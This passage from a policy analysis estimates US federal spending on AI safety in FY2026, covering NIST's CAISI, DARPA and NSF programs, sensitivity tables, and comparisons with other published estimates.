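| DARPA's ANSR | Assigned from its description; request only | Forecast International | Not counted | $4.0 million |
| Total | | | $11.0 million | $60.0 million |

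NIST accounts for all of the narrow total and 93 percent of the broad one. It has a budget line for AI and a published amount for CAISI, while other agencies doing similar work have neither, so these figures don't show that NIST does nearly all of the government's AI safety work.

### Work without a figure

The following work fits one of the definitions but has no published FY2026 amount. The entries are unknown, not zero.

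| Work | Definition | Closest published amount |
|---|---|---|
| National Nuclear Security Administration's tests of AI models | Narrow | $148.0 million line that includes them |
| Experts whom other agencies lend to CAISI's task force | Narrow | None |
| National Security Agency's AI Security Center | Unclear | None |
| AI Forge | Broad, possibly narrow | $750,000 to $3 million proposed per project |
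| NSF grants on interpretability, control and robustness | Broad, some possibly narrow | About $940 million for all AI, itself an estimate |
| DARPA's AIQ, SABER and CLARA programs | Broad | One SABER contract for $3.9 million |
| NIST guidance on protecting AI from attack | Broad | $88.0 million line for cybersecurity and privacy |
| Homeland Security's guidance on AI | Broad | None of any use |

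DARPA's missing amounts are probably larger than the $4 million for ANSR. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract for tools to assess the weaknesses of military AI systems already in use. That contract alone is almost as large as ANSR's entire request for the year. The main total excludes it because it is an award, perhaps for several years of work, and DARPA may have paid for it with FY2025 money.

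DARPA has also invited proposals for CLARA, a program to combine machine learning with automated reasoning so that people can verify and explain the results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes aims close to ANSR's. If CLARA continues some of ANSR's work, a decline in ANSR's budget would be weak evidence of a change in DARPA's spending on the subject.

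AI Forge may have had money before DARPA asked researchers for ideas in June 2026. HigherGov lists a program of that name in its summary of DARPA's former basic research element, which had $293.1 million in FY2025. The summary covers the budget that the Defense Department released in June 2025 and gives no amount for the program. DARPA may have changed its plans since then.

NSF is the largest gap in the broad total. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* uses a random sample of NSF computing grants from 2018 to 2022 to estimate that 10 to 15 percent of annual AI funding went to trustworthy AI. Robustness received about 6 percent, interpretability and fairness about 2 percent each, and privacy rose from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. The first three shares add up to about 10 percent, so privacy research seems to account for almost all of the growth to 15 percent.

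We can apply these shares to the rough figure of $940 million for AI at NSF in FY2026:

| What counts as safety | Share of AI funding | If the share holds for all NSF AI money | If it holds for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and interpretability | 8% | $75 million | $38 million |
| Also fairness and privacy | 15% | $141 million | $71 million |

The last column is more realistic because the sample came from computing research, while NSF also spends AI money on biology, geology and other fields where researchers mainly use AI as a tool. The shares are also old, since most of the sampled grants predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Interest in AI safety has grown since then, though NSF's dedicated safety program has closed.

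Adding the lowest of these amounts would raise the broad total to about $100 million, and adding the highest would raise it to about $200 million. That range is a better guess than $60 million at what the government spends. But the documented total excludes the added amounts because they are projected from old grants and nobody can trace them to FY2026 money.

The narrow total is more sensitive to missing amounts because it is so small. If the nuclear agency spent a tenth of its $148.0 million line on testing AI models, the narrow total would rise from $11 million to $25.8 million.

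### How far the totals move

The estimate involves several choices that another researcher could reasonably make differently. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Narrow, in millions | Broad, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11.0 | $60.0 |
| Use Congress's limits for NIST | $10.0 | $59.0 |
| Count ANSR as narrow | $15.0 | $60.0 |
| Leave ANSR out | $11.0 | $56.0 |
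| Add a yearly share of NSF's older safety grants | $11.0 to $11.5 | $61.5 to $63.8 |
| Use obligations for NIST | About $8 to $25 | About $56 to $74 |

Someone who studies autonomous weapons might classify ANSR as narrow spending, which would raise the narrow total by 36 percent. The broad total would stay the same because it already includes ANSR. In FY2025, when ANSR had $19 million, the same decision would have added more than CAISI's current budget to the narrow total. A claim that narrow spending has risen or fallen is therefore unreliable unless the researcher classified programs the same way in both years.

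The next change spreads the grants from NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program over four years, which better reflects activity. The main estimate counts nothing for the program because NSF probably committed all the money in earlier years.

The size of the yearly share depends on how much of the program's funding was public. If the $10.9 million the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced included all $5 million from Open Philanthropy, the public share was about $1.5 million a year. If NSF spent the full $20 million it had anticipated, the public share was about $3.8 million a year. The two projects on generative AI, which come closest to the narrow definition, would add at most $500,000 a year to the narrow total.

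Even the higher figure changes the broad total by only 6 percent. Spreading old grants over their terms also requires spreading new ones, which would move part of any multi-year grant made in FY2026 into later years. The net effect could therefore be smaller than the table shows, or negative.

Switching from appropriations to obligations has a larger effect. NIST expected to obligate $70.0 million for AI in FY2026, but the amount could be as low as about $52 million if it fell short as it did in FY2025. The broad totals in the table add $4 million for ANSR to each of these figures, although DARPA may not have obligated exactly that amount.

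The low figure for CAISI, $8 million, assumes that it committed three quarters of its $11 million. The high figure, $25 million, assumes that all of the AI line's extra $14 million belonged to CAISI, which is unlikely. Remaining money from the Technology Modernization Fund could add as much as $5.2 million to either total, if NIST's figures do not already include it. The SABER contract could add as much as $3.9 million to the broad total.

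Using the potential value of contracts would distort the estimate much more, because most of that value may never be spent. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* compares potential value with obligations for AI contracts of all kinds. New contracts for professional, scientific and technical services had $366 million in obligations and a potential value of $1.9 billion, about five times as much. New contracts for information services had $17 million in obligations and a potential value of $2.2 billion, about 129 times as much.

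### Does all of CAISI's work count as safety?

The narrow total depends entirely on CAISI, and much of CAISI's work arguably isn't safety work. Three of the five focus areas NIST lists for the center concern AI adoption and competition with China. The other two, secure deployment and protection from adversaries, are closer to the broad definition than to the narrow one.

NIST's budget submission also says that CAISI will increase the country's capacity to evaluate AI systems quickly "to promote American AI innovation", and it presents the requested increase as a way to achieve "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". If an agency's stated aim determines whether its spending counts as AI safety, this spending is industrial policy instead. Finding that a Chinese model is slower or less capable than an American one may help American companies, but it doesn't make any AI system less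 dangerous, and neither does testing whether a model's answers respect free speech.

MeriTalk notes that CAISI's name and mission statement changed when the Trump administration took over. The reasons for counting the institute as safety spending in 2024 may therefore no longer apply.

One reason to count CAISI is that its staff test whether models can help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks, and the results are useful whatever the official reason for the tests. Testing foreign models is useful too, because if a Chinese company releases a model that anyone can download, people in the United States can misuse it, and no American developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. In its FY2026 report, the Senate committee also stated a clear safety purpose by directing NIST to prioritize capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm.

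NIST's measure of success partly supports this view. The only output NIST promises for the FY2027 increase is a number of published reports on testing and evaluating frontier models, and it sets no target for exports or for the adoption of American AI. However, a report on how far China has caught up would count toward the total just as a report on biological weapons would.

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. The signatories include groups that work on AI safety, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI and the Alliance for Secure AI, as well as the software company Workday and a software industry association. The letter mentions America's technological edge before it mentions protecting the public from harm. The safety groups and businesses may want the increase for different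 reasons.

Classifying CAISI's work by task makes more sense than counting or excluding the whole center. Testing models for dangerous abilities belongs in the narrow count, whether the models are foreign or American. Looking for security flaws in a model belongs at least in the broad count. Tracking market share and promoting exports belong in neither. Tests of political content are harder to place. A model that quietly repeats a government's line gives unreliable answers, so testing for this could count as work on trustworthiness, but a test for "American values" might itself be political.

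CAISI doesn't publish its spending by task, so any division of its existing $11 million budget is a guess. One possible guide is the requested FY2027 increase of $16 million, of which $11 million would go to rapid testing. Applying that proportion to the existing budget would put $7.6 million in the narrow total. But Congress has not provided the increase, and the testing would cover performance as well as threats.

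Excluding CAISI altogether would leave a documented narrow total of zero and a broad total of $49 million. The narrow total would be zero only because no other agency has published a figure; the nuclear agency's tests would still meet the narrow definition. One advantage of including the full $11 million is that readers can check that figure, but not the $7.6 million. The narrow total is a floor only for readers who count all of CAISI's funding, since any missing amount would then raise it.

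### Estimates published by others

Nobody appears to have published a reliable total for AI safety spending across the US government. Even spending on AI research as a whole is hard to measure. SCSP (2024), the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, blamed the absence of "standardized, timely, and accurate reporting" and said that continuing resolutions make it harder still to see where the money goes. The published figures most likely to pass for a safety total measure something narrower, wider or from another year:

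| Published figure | What it covers | Main difference from this estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $55 million | All AI research at NIST in FY2026, sometimes credited to CAISI | Definition |
| $28.0 million | CAISI's budget under the FY2027 request | Year, and a request |
| $10.9 million | NSF safety grants over several years | Year, and some private money |
| 10 to 15 percent of AI grants | Trustworthy AI in NSF computing research, 2018 to 2022 | Year and definition |
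| $3.3 billion | All nondefense AI research in FY2025 | Definition and year |

*NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) describes the $55 million as CAISI's operating budget, but it is the minimum Congress set for all of NIST's AI research. The figure therefore differs from the narrow total because of a misreading, not because of a disagreement about what safety means. Anyone who relied on it would think CAISI had five times its actual budget and might mistake the requested $27 million for a cut.

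The $28.0 million in Gates and Szakal differs because it comes from the FY2027 request. The FY2026 figure in the same slides is $11.0 million, which equals the narrow total.

International comparisons also depend on how many years each announced budget covers. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, compares the funding that governments have announced for their safety institutes. The European Union did not specify how long its initial budget would last, so the Center assumed five years. If the money were meant to last two years, the EU's annual spending would be two and a half times as high as that assumption implies.

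Congress funds CAISI one year at a time, so its $11 million should be compared with a foreign government's annual funding. A multi-year total would exaggerate the gap. Comparing institutes also leaves out NIST's other $45 million for AI and everything at DARPA and NSF. Even if the comparison shows that the US institute is small, it doesn't show that the United States spends little on AI safety as a whole.

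*Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts federal spending on nondefense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in FY2025. NIST's AI line had $51.0 million that year, or about 1.5 percent of the total. The Federation of American Scientists' figure of 10 to 15 percent for trustworthy AI comes from a sample of computing research at one agency. Applying it to the full $3.3 billion would give $330 million to $495 million. Other agencies probably spend much of their AI money on using the technology in medicine, energy and other fields, so this result would be far too high if safety gets a smaller share of their grants.
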